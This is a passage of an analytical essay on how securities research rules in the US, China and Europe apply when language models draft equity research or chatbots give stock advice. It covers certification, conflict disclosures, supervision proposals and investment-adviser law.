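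The most defensible position is therefore that a human must certify the report if they formed the view in it, and the firm must certify it otherwise. If neither can do so truthfully, the broker cannot distribute the report. This comes close to banning large banks from publishing research without analysts.

### Personal views and pay when the author is a model

Regulation AC is aimed at analysts who publish opinions they don't hold. Investigators can find evidence of this in private messages. The closest equivalent for a model is to compare its ratings when it is given the same evidence under different instructions. Suppose a model rates a company a buy in 25 of 100 runs under neutral instructions, and in 70 of 100 under the broker's system prompt. The broker's instructions have shifted the ratings, and an employee who knew this would have trouble certifying the buy rating as a personal view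 formed from the evidence.

If the model rates the company a buy in 70 runs whether or not it has the broker's instructions, the instructions are not the cause, but the rating may still be too favorable because the model could have learned to prefer buys in training. Certification would not detect this, just as it does not detect excessive optimism in a human analyst who sincerely believes the ratings and can sign every report truthfully.

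Regulation AC's provisions on pay are harder to apply to a model, which earns nothing, but developers do train models with numerical rewards for preferred answers. A reward for accurate forecasts closely resembles pay based on how well an analyst's opinions turn out, which the SEC said Regulation AC is not meant to cover. A reward for answers that customers like is more worrying, because customers may like good news about stocks they own.

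The developer's fee could also depend on the model's recommendations. If buy ratings produce more trades, a fee set as a share of the broker's commissions would rise with the number of buy ratings, while a flat license fee would not. Regulation AC would not reveal this conflict, because its certification about pay covers the analyst's compensation. An analyst on a fixed salary could truthfully certify that no part of their pay depended on the rating, even if the company that supplied the drafting tool earned more from a buy.

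### What Rule 2241 requires firms to disclose

Rule 2241 requires specific disclosures in every research report on shares. Most of them concern the firm and apply equally to AI-written reports, because they do not depend on who or what wrote the text. The disclosures about the analyst still apply when a human analyst is responsible, but the rule requires no equivalent disclosures about the model.

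| Item | What the report must show | If a model writes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | What each rating means, and the percentage of the firm's rated securities that are buys, holds and sells | Unchanged |
| Ratings of banking clients | The percentage of companies in each rating category that used the firm's banking services in the past 12 months | Unchanged |
| Price chart | Daily closing prices for up to three years, marked with each rating and target price, once the firm has covered the stock for a year | Unchanged |
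| Banking income | Whether the firm managed an offering for the company or earned banking fees from it in the past 12 months, or expects or seeks fees in the next three | Unchanged |
| Other income | Whether the company paid the firm for anything else or was its client in the past 12 months, and for what kinds of services | Unchanged |
| Firm's holdings | Whether the firm owns 1% or more of any class of the company's common shares | Unchanged |
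| Market making | Whether the firm makes a market in the shares, which means standing ready to buy and sell them | Unchanged |
| Analyst's holdings | Any financial interest that the analyst or the analyst's household has in the company | Covers only the human analyst |
| Analyst's pay | Whether the analyst's pay depends partly on banking revenue, or the company paid the analyst | Covers only the human analyst |
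| Other conflicts | Any other material conflict of the analyst or firm that the analyst, or an employee able to influence the report, knows or should know about | Applies, but how far is unclear |

Even the unchanged items may be less informative. The percentages of buys, holds and sells cover every security the firm rates. Suppose a broker's human analysts rate 300 stocks and give 57% of them a buy, while a model rates another 700 and gives 90% of them a buy. Every report would show that about 80% of the firm's ratings are buys, so a reader of a machine-written report could not tell that the model's figure is 90%. Separate percentages for human and machine ratings would show this with little extra work.

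The price chart has a similar weakness. It shows the date of each rating change but not the cause. If the broker installs a new version of the model in March and 40 ratings rise that week, each company's chart will look as though the company's outlook had improved.

No item requires a firm to disclose that a model wrote the report, or to disclose the developer's name, the model's version, its system prompt, the end date of its training data or the number of drafts the analyst discarded. The item on other conflicts could cover a system prompt that favors the bank's clients, since that would be the firm's own conflict. It would not obviously cover an optimistic bias from training, because that is a defect in the tool and the firm may have no stake in it.

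The required disclosures also include no specific item for the firm's dealings with the developer. FINRA does regulate a comparable relationship, between a broker and an outside company whose research it distributes. The broker must label the research so that readers know who prepared it, and must disclose any material conflict that could have influenced its choice of provider. These requirements probably do not apply when a broker licenses a vendor's model and generates the reports in-house, because the broker is then the producer, even if the text is identical to a report the vendor could have sold it.

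### When a developer's model writes about the developer's shares

The lack of an item on developers matters most when the analysis covers the developer itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, filed to go public on October 26, 2026, according to Fortune's article that month on its share structure. Any broker that uses a listed developer's model for research will have to decide whether to use it to analyze that developer's shares.

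Suppose a bank pays a newly listed AI developer $20 million a year for its language model, and the bank's analyst uses the model to draft a report with a buy rating on the developer. The bank did not underwrite the developer's IPO and has no other business with it. The bank owns 0.4% of the developer's shares, and the analyst owns none.

The bank would have no banking income to disclose. The item on other income covers money that the developer pays the bank, but here the bank pays the developer. The item on clients covers the developer as a client of the bank, but here the bank is the developer's client. The bank's 0.4% stake is below the 1% threshold, although it would be worth $2 billion if the developer were worth $500 billion. The analyst can honestly certify the report if they agree with it. So the bank could satisfy every specific item without telling readers that the company covered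 in the report made the model that drafted it.

The remaining item covers other material conflicts. The bank could argue that its license is an ordinary purchase, since the fee is the same whatever the rating. Banks routinely buy products from companies they rate, and an analyst who writes about Microsoft in Microsoft Word has no conflict worth mentioning.

Unlike a word processor, however, the model proposes a rating. The developer chose the model's training data, can change the model during the year, and gains if the model describes the developer favorably. The bank may also want to stay on good terms with the developer, for example because it is negotiating a renewal or wants early access to the next model. A regulator could reasonably call these facts, taken together, a material conflict. This argument is weakened because the item covers only conflicts of the analyst and the firm. The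 developer's interest in its own share price is not a conflict of either, so the case for disclosure rests on the bank's dependence on the developer. The $2 billion stake would be a simpler ground, since it gives the bank a direct interest in the share price.

The same arrangement could break Rule 2241's ban on showing a company its rating or target price before publication. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the subject of the report controls the computers that process the whole draft. Automatic processing is probably not a "review", but a developer's employee who read the stored text for any reason would be reviewing it. The bank could reduce this risk with a contract that stops the developer from storing or reading its drafts, or by running the model on its own servers.

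Switching to a competitor's model for this one report would remove the developer's influence, but the competitor may benefit if investors think less of the developer. The bank could run two models from different developers on the same evidence and have the analyst explain any difference in their ratings. It could also add a plain statement to the front page: "The company analysed in this report made the AI model that drafted it. We paid the company $20 million last year." Rule 2241 does not prevent a firm from disclosing more than the rule requires.

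### FINRA's guidance on generative AI

FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral, so they apply to a firm's conduct whatever tools it uses. Its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) reminded firms that this covers generative AI, including models from outside suppliers and AI features in products a firm already owns. The notice mentions summaries of a firm's own research reports as one promising use. It creates no new requirements or interpretations, but it invites firms to ask FINRA for an interpretation if they find a rule ambiguous. A broker could ask who counts as the research analyst under Rule 2241, but FINRA's answer would not settle the same question under Regulation AC, which is an SEC rule.

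In an advertising FAQ posted in May 2024, FINRA told firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generates them, so a broker cannot blame the model for a misleading report. This rule is strong where the duty falls on the firm, as it does for most disclosures. Applying existing rules unchanged to AI helps less with duties that fall on a person, such as certification, because it leaves open which person that is.

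According to the same answers, how a firm should supervise a chatbot's messages depends on how many people receive them. A written message that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication, and one that goes to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which firms may review more flexibly.

The way the rules count readers creates a larger gap for research. Rule 2241 and Regulation AC both generally exclude analysis that goes to fewer than 15 people, which suits an analyst's note to a few clients. But a broker's chatbot could write a separate analysis of the same company for each of 50,000 customers. Each answer would have one reader, so the rules, taken literally, would not require a certification or any of the disclosures in the table. A regulator could treat near-identical answers as a single report with 50,000 readers, but neither rule explicitly provides for this.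 FINRA's standards for fair and balanced communications would still apply to every message, as would the SEC's Regulation Best Interest when a broker uses AI to recommend a trade to a retail customer.

A ban on performance projections also limits what such a chatbot can tell customers. Almazora (2026) explains in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that FINRA's Rule 2210, on communications with the public, long allowed projections in only three settings, one of which was price targets in research reports. In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, but it generally does not cover messages to a mass audience. If a chatbot's answer is not a research report, the research exception does not cover a target price in it. A broker that wants to give ordinary customers machine-written target prices may therefore have to publish them as research, with all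 the disclosures that research requires.

FINRA gives its most detailed advice in *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report. It defines bias to include outputs skewed by a model's design or by limited, inaccurate or outdated training data. This covers leanings from training, which the conflict rules mostly miss. FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check results for errors and bias. A bank that did this could reconstruct why 40 ratings changed in one week, and an examiner could find the drafts an analyst rejected before settling on a buy rating. However, FINRA says only that firms "may want to consider" these steps, so the section does not itself require them.

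### Notice 26-14 and prior approval

FINRA Rule 2210 currently requires a registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate qualification, to approve most retail communications before a firm uses them. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on July 9, FINRA proposed to drop this general requirement. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which kinds of communication need approval in advance, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications and whether the text recommends an investment. Firms that did not review everything beforehand would have to train staff, monitor what they sent and keep evidence that the procedures worked. One reason for the change is the speed and volume of AI-generated text, and firms had told FINRA that approving each item by hand fits badly with using AI to review communications.

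Research reports for retail investors would keep their current protection. A firm's procedures would have to provide for a qualified principal to review each report before first use, and a supervisory analyst, a specialist qualified to approve research, could still do this. The time needed for review would limit how much AI-written research a firm could publish. If a model wrote 5,000 reports a day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the firm would need about 52 reviewers working eight-hour days.

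Under the proposal, it would therefore matter more whether a text is a research report. A broker could have its model write shorter notes that praise a stock but contain too little information to count as research. The broker's own procedures would then determine whether anyone read those notes before customers did.

FINRA also proposed to delete the disclosures that Rule 2210 requires in retail communications that recommend securities, such as whether the firm makes a market in the stock and whether the person who prepared the text has a financial interest in it. General standards of fairness and balance would replace them. Research reports would still need the disclosures in Rule 2241, but short notes would no longer have a list of required disclosures. FINRA expects the change to have no significant economic costs or benefits. That may be right for human-written notes, but if a model can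 produce thousands of short recommendations cheaply, more investors will receive recommendations without specific disclosures.

It is hard to tell how much protection prior approval gives. FINRA reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first using them between 2023 and 2025, and found that 10% did not fully comply with its rules. Principals should already have approved these communications, so approval evidently misses many violations. The figure includes technical violations, and about 150,000 of the filings concerned investment funds, so it is only a rough guide to how well reviewers would catch problems in research.

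*Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, written in a personal capacity by a specialist in model risk, argues that FINRA framed the choice wrongly and that firms should have to demonstrate control over the system that produces the content, whether or not someone approves each item beforehand. This is persuasive for biases that a model acquires in training. A reviewer who reads one buy rating with a sensible explanation has no reason to object, and the bias shows only when someone counts the ratings across hundreds of reports. Reviewing individual reports still helps catch invented figures and missing disclosures. A research rule suited to AI would need both control over the system and review of individual reports, but the notice keeps only the review as a specific duty for research.

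Notice 26-14 has not changed any rule. The comment period closed on September 11, 2026, but the proposal is still at the request-for-comment stage. It must also go through SEC review and may be revised before FINRA can set an effective date (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026, *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*). Until any change takes effect, a principal must approve an AI-written retail communication in advance wherever the current rule requires approval of a human-written one.

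## How China and Europe treat AI-assisted research

FINRA has mostly left US brokers to decide how they check AI output. China's brokers' association gave brokers there a more direct instruction in October 2026, four months after a suspected AI error in a published report. The main European rules predate today's language models, but they are easier to apply to a report that no human wrote because they bind companies as well as people.

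### A two-year-old meeting in a new report

In June 2026 the Chinese broker Founder Securities published a property market report saying that an executive meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on June 7, 2026 had called for new measures to reduce unsold housing and steady the market. No such meeting took place that day, and the nearest one, on June 5, had nothing to do with property. *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), an article in the newspaper Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), explained that the passage matches the official account of a meeting on June 7, 2024. An investor who trusted the report would have mistaken a two-year-old policy for new government support.

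Nobody has established how the error arose. People in the industry generally thought that accurate wording with a wrong date looked like a hallucination, meaning a fact that a language model invents or garbles. The article also describes another possibility, in which an AI tool collects web text that already has the wrong date and an analyst uses it without checking. In that case the tool's source would be at fault, and the model might have copied it faithfully. An analyst working from old notes could make the same mistake without any AI. Checking the government's website would have caught the error in all three cases.

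Tian Lihui, who heads the finance school at Nankai University, proposed stricter controls in the same article. Every policy statement and figure would link to its original source. AI tools would not be allowed to supply policy dates or key figures directly, and a person would have to check them. Firms would also record each AI edit and the employee responsible for it. That record could capture the rating changes between drafts that Rule 2241 mostly leaves unrecorded.

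### The association's instruction and how far it binds

The Securities Association of China is the self-regulatory body that all Chinese brokers must join. In May 2026 it began surveying them about their research business in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *CSRC investigates securities firms' research report business* (2026). In October it sent them a statistical report on the survey's subject, with a list of problems and recommendations. The association complained that brokers generally had not defined where analysts may use AI, that they had no requirements for AI-supplied material, and that some analysts had used false, unchecked AI content in public. The newspapers' accounts give no names, so it is unclear from the complaint what happened at Founder.

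*中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容*, a short item in the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), describes the recommendation on AI. Brokers should create an internal process to check AI output for truthfulness, logic and compliance, and analysts may not directly adopt unverified AI-generated data, views, market projections or research conclusions.

The ban is strongly worded, but a longer article from the same month, 证券时报's *个别分析师发表片面观点！中证协点名研报乱象，杜绝博眼球行为*, presents the document's recommendations as advice for firms' reference. A broker would therefore not break a rule merely by ignoring that advice. Li Jianfeng (李, 2026) gave the document more weight in a Securities Times opinion column, *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师*, calling the ban a red line and the checking process a first for industry norms.

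The advice could still have some force through the association's existing code of practice for research, which has no provision on AI but requires a dedicated analyst to review a report's quality before publication. If a broker published an invented figure, the association could treat this as a failure of quality review, and the October advice would make it hard for the broker to claim it was unaware of the risk.

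In October the association also consulted on a draft code for sponsor representatives, the bankers who vouch for companies that want to go public. The draft would forbid them to substitute AI output for their professional judgment, 证券时报 reported. If the association adopts it, this ban will be part of a code of conduct, whereas the ban for analysts is a recommendation in a statistical report.

In Li's reading, the analyst who signs a report remains responsible for it, and AI shifts the work from writing to checking. According to the association, 98 brokers published 205,503 research reports in 2025, while research departments had 308 quality reviewers and 261 compliance reviewers. If the quality reviewers had shared the work equally over 250 days, each would have handled about 2.7 reports a day. That leaves time to read a report critically, but probably not to trace every figure to its source.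 Most of that tracing must fall to the 5,886 registered analysts, who averaged about 35 reports each.

Brokers also have a financial reason to produce more research with fewer people. Commissions from institutional clients, which supply 86% of research departments' income, fell 17.55% in 2025 to 15.9 billion yuan. Li warned that firms under this pressure could use AI to mass-produce poor reports.

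### What accuracy checks miss

An analyst can verify a figure by finding its source, but a conclusion is harder to verify. Li suggested testing whether a model's argument is consistent and reassessing the assumptions behind its profit forecasts. Several conclusions can pass those checks. Suppose a company's profit rose by 12% while its debt doubled. One draft opens with the profit and rates the shares a buy, while another opens with the debt and rates them a hold. Both may have correct figures and sound reasoning, even if the broker chose the first to please a banking client.

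The association's compliance check could in principle cover that choice, because a report that breaks the conflict rules does not comply. But the association presented the whole process as a defense against hallucination. Brokers still have to look to older rules for conflicts of interest.

The Shanghai office of China's securities regulator enforced those rules in May 2026, when it issued a warning letter to Everbright Securities for failing to prevent conflicts between its research and its other securities business, 经济参考报 reported. The article does not mention AI, but the rule would apply in the same way if a model had drafted the research, because the failure was in how the firm separated its businesses.

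In a criminal case that became public in late 2025, two analysts at one company's research arm took money from a man who wanted a report on Litong Electronics to draw investors' attention to its shares. Zou, a chief electronics analyst, took 180,000 yuan, and Cheng, a senior analyst, took 50,000 yuan. The court sent both to prison and fined them, and the authorities recovered the money.

The association's new process would not necessarily have caught them. An analyst who takes a bribe could give a model only favorable documents, check every figure in its draft and sign a report with no false statements. Investigators would have to find evidence of the payment, which is the offence.

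The association's October report does address one type of payment, the fees that brokers' research departments pay outside experts for consultations. In 2025, 59 brokers paid such fees, which averaged 1.86% of research income but exceeded 10% at five firms. The association warned that the fees can disguise improper payments, and told brokers to verify experts' qualifications and confirm that the services were real. A broker that licenses a language model is also buying outside expertise, and the model's developer may have its own interest in the companies the model discusses, so the same questions about what the broker is paying for would be worth asking.

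The research departments' income may also create a conflict. Forty-four departments received money from other parts of their own firm, and at one broker this exceeded the commissions from institutional clients, 证券时报 reported. If the money comes from bankers, research depends on banking in much the way that Agrawal and Chen measured in the United States. In October 2025 the association had advised brokers to make research more independent and to rely less on commissions and more on consulting and data fees, according to 中国证券报 (2025), the China Securities Journal. Fees that do not rise with trading would weaken one reason to prefer buy ratings, whether a person or a model chooses the rating.

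China also has a rule that could catch profit forecasts that are far too high, whether a banker pressed for them or a model learned to be optimistic in training. In February 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange revised its guidance on misconduct in share offerings, setting standards for judging afterwards whether the profit forecasts in brokers' research on new listings came true and how the shares performed over the medium and long term.

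### Who produces an investment recommendation in Europe

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since July 2016. Under Article 20, anyone who produces or distributes an investment recommendation must take reasonable care to present it objectively and must disclose their interests and conflicts. This duty falls on companies as well as individuals, because the regulation defines a person as a natural or legal person. Regulation AC, by contrast, defines a research analyst as a natural person.

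An investment recommendation is information that explicitly or implicitly suggests an investment strategy and is intended for the public or for distribution channels. An opinion on what a share is worth can qualify. The regulation covers both direct and indirect proposals from professionals, a group that includes independent analysts, investment firms, banks, other businesses that mainly produce recommendations, and the people who work for them. It covers anyone else only when they directly propose a particular investment decision.

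If a bank publishes a note that values a share at €12 when it trades at €9, the note is a recommendation even if it never uses the word "buy". A hobby blogger who publishes the same valuation probably falls outside the definition unless they also tell readers to buy the share.

The definition also depends on the intended audience. An answer that a broker's chatbot gives to a single customer may not be meant for the public, in which case Article 20 would not apply. But if the chatbot presents a trade as suitable for that customer, the answer is investment advice under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and the broker must assess whether the trade is suitable. Together, the two laws leave a smaller gap than the US exclusion for analysis sent to fewer than 15 people, but they might not cover a general opinion that a chatbot gives privately to one customer.

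### What European publishers must name and disclose

Delegated Regulation 2016/958, which supplements Article 20, sets out the details. A recommendation must give the names and job titles of the people involved in producing it, and the name of the company they work for. Investment firms and banks must also name their regulator. Producers must separate facts from opinions, identify their important sources and warn readers if a source may be unreliable. They must label forecasts and target prices, show when they completed the recommendation, and be able to justify it to the regulator on request. If a European broker had put Founder's passage into a recommendation on a listed property company, the rules on sources would have applied whether or not the broker had used AI.

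Professional producers must also summarize their valuation method and tell readers where to find important information about any proprietary model they used. The drafters probably had financial models in mind, so a broker could dispute whether a licensed language model counts. If it does, European readers are entitled to more information about the model than US readers are under Rule 2241.

The specific disclosures of conflicts resemble the American ones, with different thresholds.

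| Item | US Rule 2241 | EU Delegated Regulation 2016/958 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's stake in the company | 1% or more of any class of common shares | Net long or short position above 0.5% of the company's share capital |
| Company's stake in the publisher | No specific item | Above 5% of the publisher's share capital |
| Share offerings | Managed or co-managed one in the past 12 months | Lead or co-lead manager of a public offer in the past 12 months |
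| Buys, holds and sells | Percentages in each report | Proportions, published every quarter |

A net position is what the publisher owns minus what it has sold short. A bank that owns 0.8% of a company and has sold short 0.4% has a net long position of 0.4%, which is below the European threshold. The quarterly proportions, like the US percentages, can hide a model's ratings among those of human analysts.

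The delegated regulation also requires publishers, regardless of any threshold, to disclose all relationships and circumstances that could reasonably be expected to impair the recommendation's objectivity. This includes the conflicts of any natural or legal person who works for the publisher, under a contract or otherwise, and was involved in producing the recommendation.

That wording could matter for the bank in the earlier example, which uses a listed AI developer's model to draft a buy report on that developer. The bank's 0.4% stake is below the European threshold too. But the developer is a legal person that supplies the bank under a contract, and its model drafted the report. A regulator could therefore argue that the developer was involved in producing the recommendation and that the bank must disclose the developer's interest in its own share price. The US item on other conflicts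 does not cover that interest. The bank could reply that a software supplier does not "work for" its customers in this sense, and that a toolmaker isn't involved in each report written with its tool. The argument for disclosure is stronger if the developer runs the model on its own servers and adjusts it for the bank.

### Whether rules for companies work better for AI

US and EU rules differ most clearly for the broker whose model writes reports on 2,000 small companies. Under Regulation AC, it is uncertain who, if anyone, must certify a report when no employee has formed a view of the company. In the EU, the broker is a legal person that produces recommendations, so it must itself present them objectively, disclose conflicts and justify its recommendations to the regulator. It must also name any employees who took part. If none did, it can still name itself, and its other duties still apply.

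European law therefore covers AI output more readily, and because it binds companies, finding someone responsible is easier. Unlike the American rule, however, it does not require anyone to certify that they believe the rating. A European publisher could issue a machine's rating that nobody at the firm believes and still comply, as long as it took reasonable care over the presentation and disclosed its conflicts.

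The EU's conflict disclosures, like the American ones, do little about optimism a model acquires in training. However, the duty to justify a recommendation on request gives European regulators some leverage, because they could ask why a model rated 90% of the companies it covered a buy. After Brexit the UK kept its own versions of the Market Abuse Regulation and the delegated regulation, so most of this reasoning applies there too.

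### Research, marketing and reports that companies pay for

MiFID II also distinguishes investment research from marketing. An investment firm that presents a recommendation as objective or independent must follow rules that protect its analysts from the rest of the firm. One rule requires the firm to separate analysts physically from colleagues whose interests may conflict with those of the research's readers, although smaller or simpler firms can use other information barriers. The United States had a similar requirement until the settlement ended.

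A firm that does not follow the independence rules must label its recommendation a marketing communication and state clearly that it did not prepare the text under those rules. This makes it easy for a broker to publish machine-written opinions without setting up a research department around the model. The Market Abuse Regulation still applies, so the broker must disclose its stake and banking ties.

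EU Directive 2024/2811 amended the MiFID II rules for issuer-sponsored research, which the company under analysis pays for, fully or in part. Such reports are often the only coverage a small company gets. The directive gave member states until June 5, 2026 to adopt the changes. Investment firms may distribute a report as "issuer-sponsored research" only if its producer followed an EU code of conduct, and the front page must state that it did. A report the company paid for that does not follow the code must be labeled as marketing.

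These rules would not have stopped the secret payment in the Litong case. They are designed for open payments, which AI may make more common because a research company that can draft a report in minutes can offer paid coverage to thousands of small companies. Investors can learn from a label who paid for a report, but not whether the research company instructed its model to favor paying customers. Preventing such instructions will depend largely on how strictly the code protects independence and whether anyone checks the prompts.

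### What regulators have told firms and investors about AI

European regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. In a May 2024 statement on retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. This is consistent with the Market Abuse Regulation's focus on the firm. In March 2025, ESMA warned investors that publicly available AI tools can give inaccurate or misleading answers and that regulators do not supervise them as investment advisers. That warning was aimed at people who have no authorized firm to hold responsible.

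The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business. If a British bank's model published biased research, the FCA could look for the manager responsible for the research business even if no analyst had signed the research.

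The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global body of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. The risks it listed included dependence on a few outside suppliers and overreliance on AI output. Dependence on suppliers usually raises concerns about outages, but it can also spread bias. If many brokers license the same model, its biases will appear in all their ratings, and an investor who compares several brokers may mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

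In March 2026 Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, published *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a paper by two of its staff, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), that does not necessarily represent its views. At the start of every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score how likely each share in Spain's Ibex 35 index was to beat the index. They recorded the scores before the month's returns existed, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training.

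The researchers used three methods. In the first, they asked only for a score, as a casual investor might. In the second, they specified the financial measures to use and the weight of each. In the third, they started from the chatbot's structured answer and corrected its errors over several rounds of conversation. They also tested whether the chatbots did better with companies' official filings attached.

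The chatbots misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next and relied on outdated or invented information. They could beat the market when people guided and supervised them, and the official filings made their forecasts more accurate. These results support the Chinese association's demand for verification, though ten months in one national market is a short test of stock picking.

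The results with human correction need extra caution because hindsight may have made supervision look more valuable than it is. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk let these conversations run past the first trading day of the month, when the test portfolios started. They restricted the chatbots to information from before the month began, but the people correcting the answers could have seen how prices had moved since.

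## Chatbots and research sellers that are not brokers

Investors can now ask a general chatbot instead of a broker whether to buy a stock. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports that 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, use AI tools to choose or change investments. Regulation AC and FINRA's rules bind brokers and people connected to them, so they do not apply to OpenAI when ChatGPT gives an opinion on a stock. OpenAI's duties to the user depend largely on whether it counts as an investment adviser.

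### When advice makes a company an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who regularly issues reports on securities for compensation. A "person" can be a company, so this law, unlike Regulation AC, can apply without identifying a human author.

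Advisers have a fiduciary duty to their clients. Caspi, Felber and Gillis's *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* divides it into a duty of loyalty, which includes disclosing conflicts of interest, and a duty of care, which requires advice that suits the client's goals and risk tolerance.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT "should I buy this stock?" and it answers yes. The answer is plainly about a security, but OpenAI could dispute the other two parts of the definition of an investment adviser. It could argue that nobody pays it for investment advice, since subscribers pay the same whatever they ask about, and that its business is general software. SEC staff interpreted both parts broadly in 1987. They counted any economic benefit as compensation, even without a separate charge for advice, and treated a firm as being in the business of giving advice if it gave specific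 advice on more than rare, isolated occasions.

A chatbot with many users would easily meet the staff's frequency test. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions and financial planning. It also includes the disclaimer that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". This helps show that OpenAI does not present itself as an adviser, but a company can meet the staff's test by giving the advice, whatever the label.

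The law firm Stradley Ronon (2023) raised another possible defense, that an AI service resembles the calculating technology that regulators have previously excluded from the definition. The comparison works for a chatbot that computes a price-earnings ratio from figures the user supplies, but it is much weaker for one that weighs the evidence and recommends a purchase.

### Lowe v. SEC and the exclusion for publishers

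A company that otherwise meets the definition of an adviser is excluded if it publishes a genuine newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is Lowe v. SEC (1985). Christopher Lowe published newsletters that recommended buying, selling or holding particular stocks. The SEC had revoked his advisory company's registration after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money, and it sued to stop the newsletters.

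The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe based on the wording of the Act, so it did not have to decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment. The Court held that a publication is genuine if it offers disinterested commentary and does not promote securities in which the publisher has an interest. Its circulation is general and regular if the publisher sells it on the open market and does not time issues to exploit particular market events. Although Lowe's semimonthly newsletter had appeared only eight times in 15 months, the Court considered it regular enough. It also found it significant that Lowe did not control subscribers' money or deal with them individually about their investments.

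In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied these tests to a company that gave more than 200,000 paying subscribers access to computer-generated grades for thousands of stocks. Subscribers who linked their brokerage accounts received alerts when ratings changed on shares they owned. Two subscribers sued to recover their fees, arguing that Seeking Alpha was an unregistered adviser and that its contracts were void.

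Judge Victor Marrero dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. He reasoned that the alerts merely filtered material any subscriber could find, and that filtering general content by someone's portfolio does not make it personal. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Seeking Alpha created anything specifically for them and delivered it only to them.

They had also relied on Weiss Research, a 2006 SEC case about a newsletter publisher that offered to send trading instructions directly to subscribers' brokers for automatic execution. The SEC found that this effectively gave the publisher discretion over subscribers' trading, so the publisher lost the exclusion for that service.

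| Service | What the customer receives | Seller's control over the customer's money | Covered by the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe's newsletters | The same text as other subscribers | None | Yes |
| Weiss Research's auto-trading | Instructions sent straight to the customer's broker | Effective control over trades | No |
| Seeking Alpha | General ratings, filtered by the customer's portfolio | None | Yes, on the facts alleged |
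| ChatGPT with linked accounts | A new answer based on the user's finances and goals | None | Undecided |

### Does an answer written for one user still qualify?

Since June 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro users in the United States have been able to link their financial accounts to the chatbot. It can see their balances, transactions, investments and debts, and can remember goals such as buying a car, but it cannot change the accounts. For example, a user with linked accounts might ask whether to buy a chipmaker's shares, and ChatGPT might reply that the purchase would put 40% of their savings into one industry two years before they plan to retire.

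The argument for treating ChatGPT's answers as publishing starts from Lowe, in which the Supreme Court was concerned with person-to-person relationships where a client trusts an adviser, often with money. ChatGPT has no access to the user's money, and no employee reads the question. OpenAI makes the same model available to every subscriber, so the user's details could be seen as an elaborate filter on it. Requiring a license before software may answer questions about shares would also restrict speech, and the Court stressed that Congress did not want to license the press through the Advisers Act. The publisher in Lowe even advertised a telephone hotline that subscribers could call for current information.

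The filter argument is the weak point. A Seeking Alpha rating exists before a subscriber links an account, and other subscribers can look up the same rating. The chatbot's warning about the user's savings did not exist until the user asked, and nobody else will receive it. The warning is therefore the kind of content that Judge Marrero noted was absent. The reply also has no circulation in any ordinary sense.

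An answer that takes account of the user's finances therefore probably falls outside the exclusion. The case for exclusion is stronger when the user gives only the company's name, because the answer is not personal and thousands of others may receive much the same text. Providers therefore have an incentive to build chatbots that ignore the user's debts and age, which is legally safer than asking about them, even though a chatbot that asks is likely to give better advice.

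### Who would be the adviser

The model itself cannot be the adviser, because it is neither a human nor a company. Caspi and colleagues argue that no clearly identifiable group or company can be held liable for a general chatbot's advice. This seems overstated for ChatGPT, since one company trains the model, sets its instructions and collects the subscription fees. The argument is stronger for models that people download and run on their own computers. The developers of these models receive no fee and never see the questions, so it would be hard to show that they advise anyone for compensation.

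When a company builds a stock-picking app on a developer's model, the company is more naturally the adviser than the developer is. It chooses the app's purpose, writes the system prompt and charges the customer, while the developer may not know the app exists.

*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Investment Markets* (Hauptman, 2024) describes Magnifi as an investment adviser that offers guidance through a chatbot. PortfolioPilot registered through its parent company, Global Predictions, but the Fox Business article *AI-powered investment platform becomes first non-human financial advisor regulated by SEC* described the software itself as the adviser. In March 2024, Global Predictions settled SEC charges that it had made false claims about its AI, including that it was the first regulated AI financial adviser.

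According to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, the developer or operator of a tool that places trades could count as a broker, depending on how involved it is in users' transactions. FINRA's rules could then apply.

### Fraud rules and Section 17(b)

The rules against securities fraud apply to everyone, registered or not. The main one, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, but only if the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. If a chatbot invents a company's profits and a user buys the shares, the deployer has probably not committed fraud, because it did not know about the error.

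It would be different if the deployer bought shares, told its model to recommend them and sold as users pushed up the price. In SEC v. Park, a 2000 case that the Seeking Alpha plaintiffs also cited, the SEC similarly alleged that a website operator with thousands of members hid personal interests in recommended stocks and posted false performance results.

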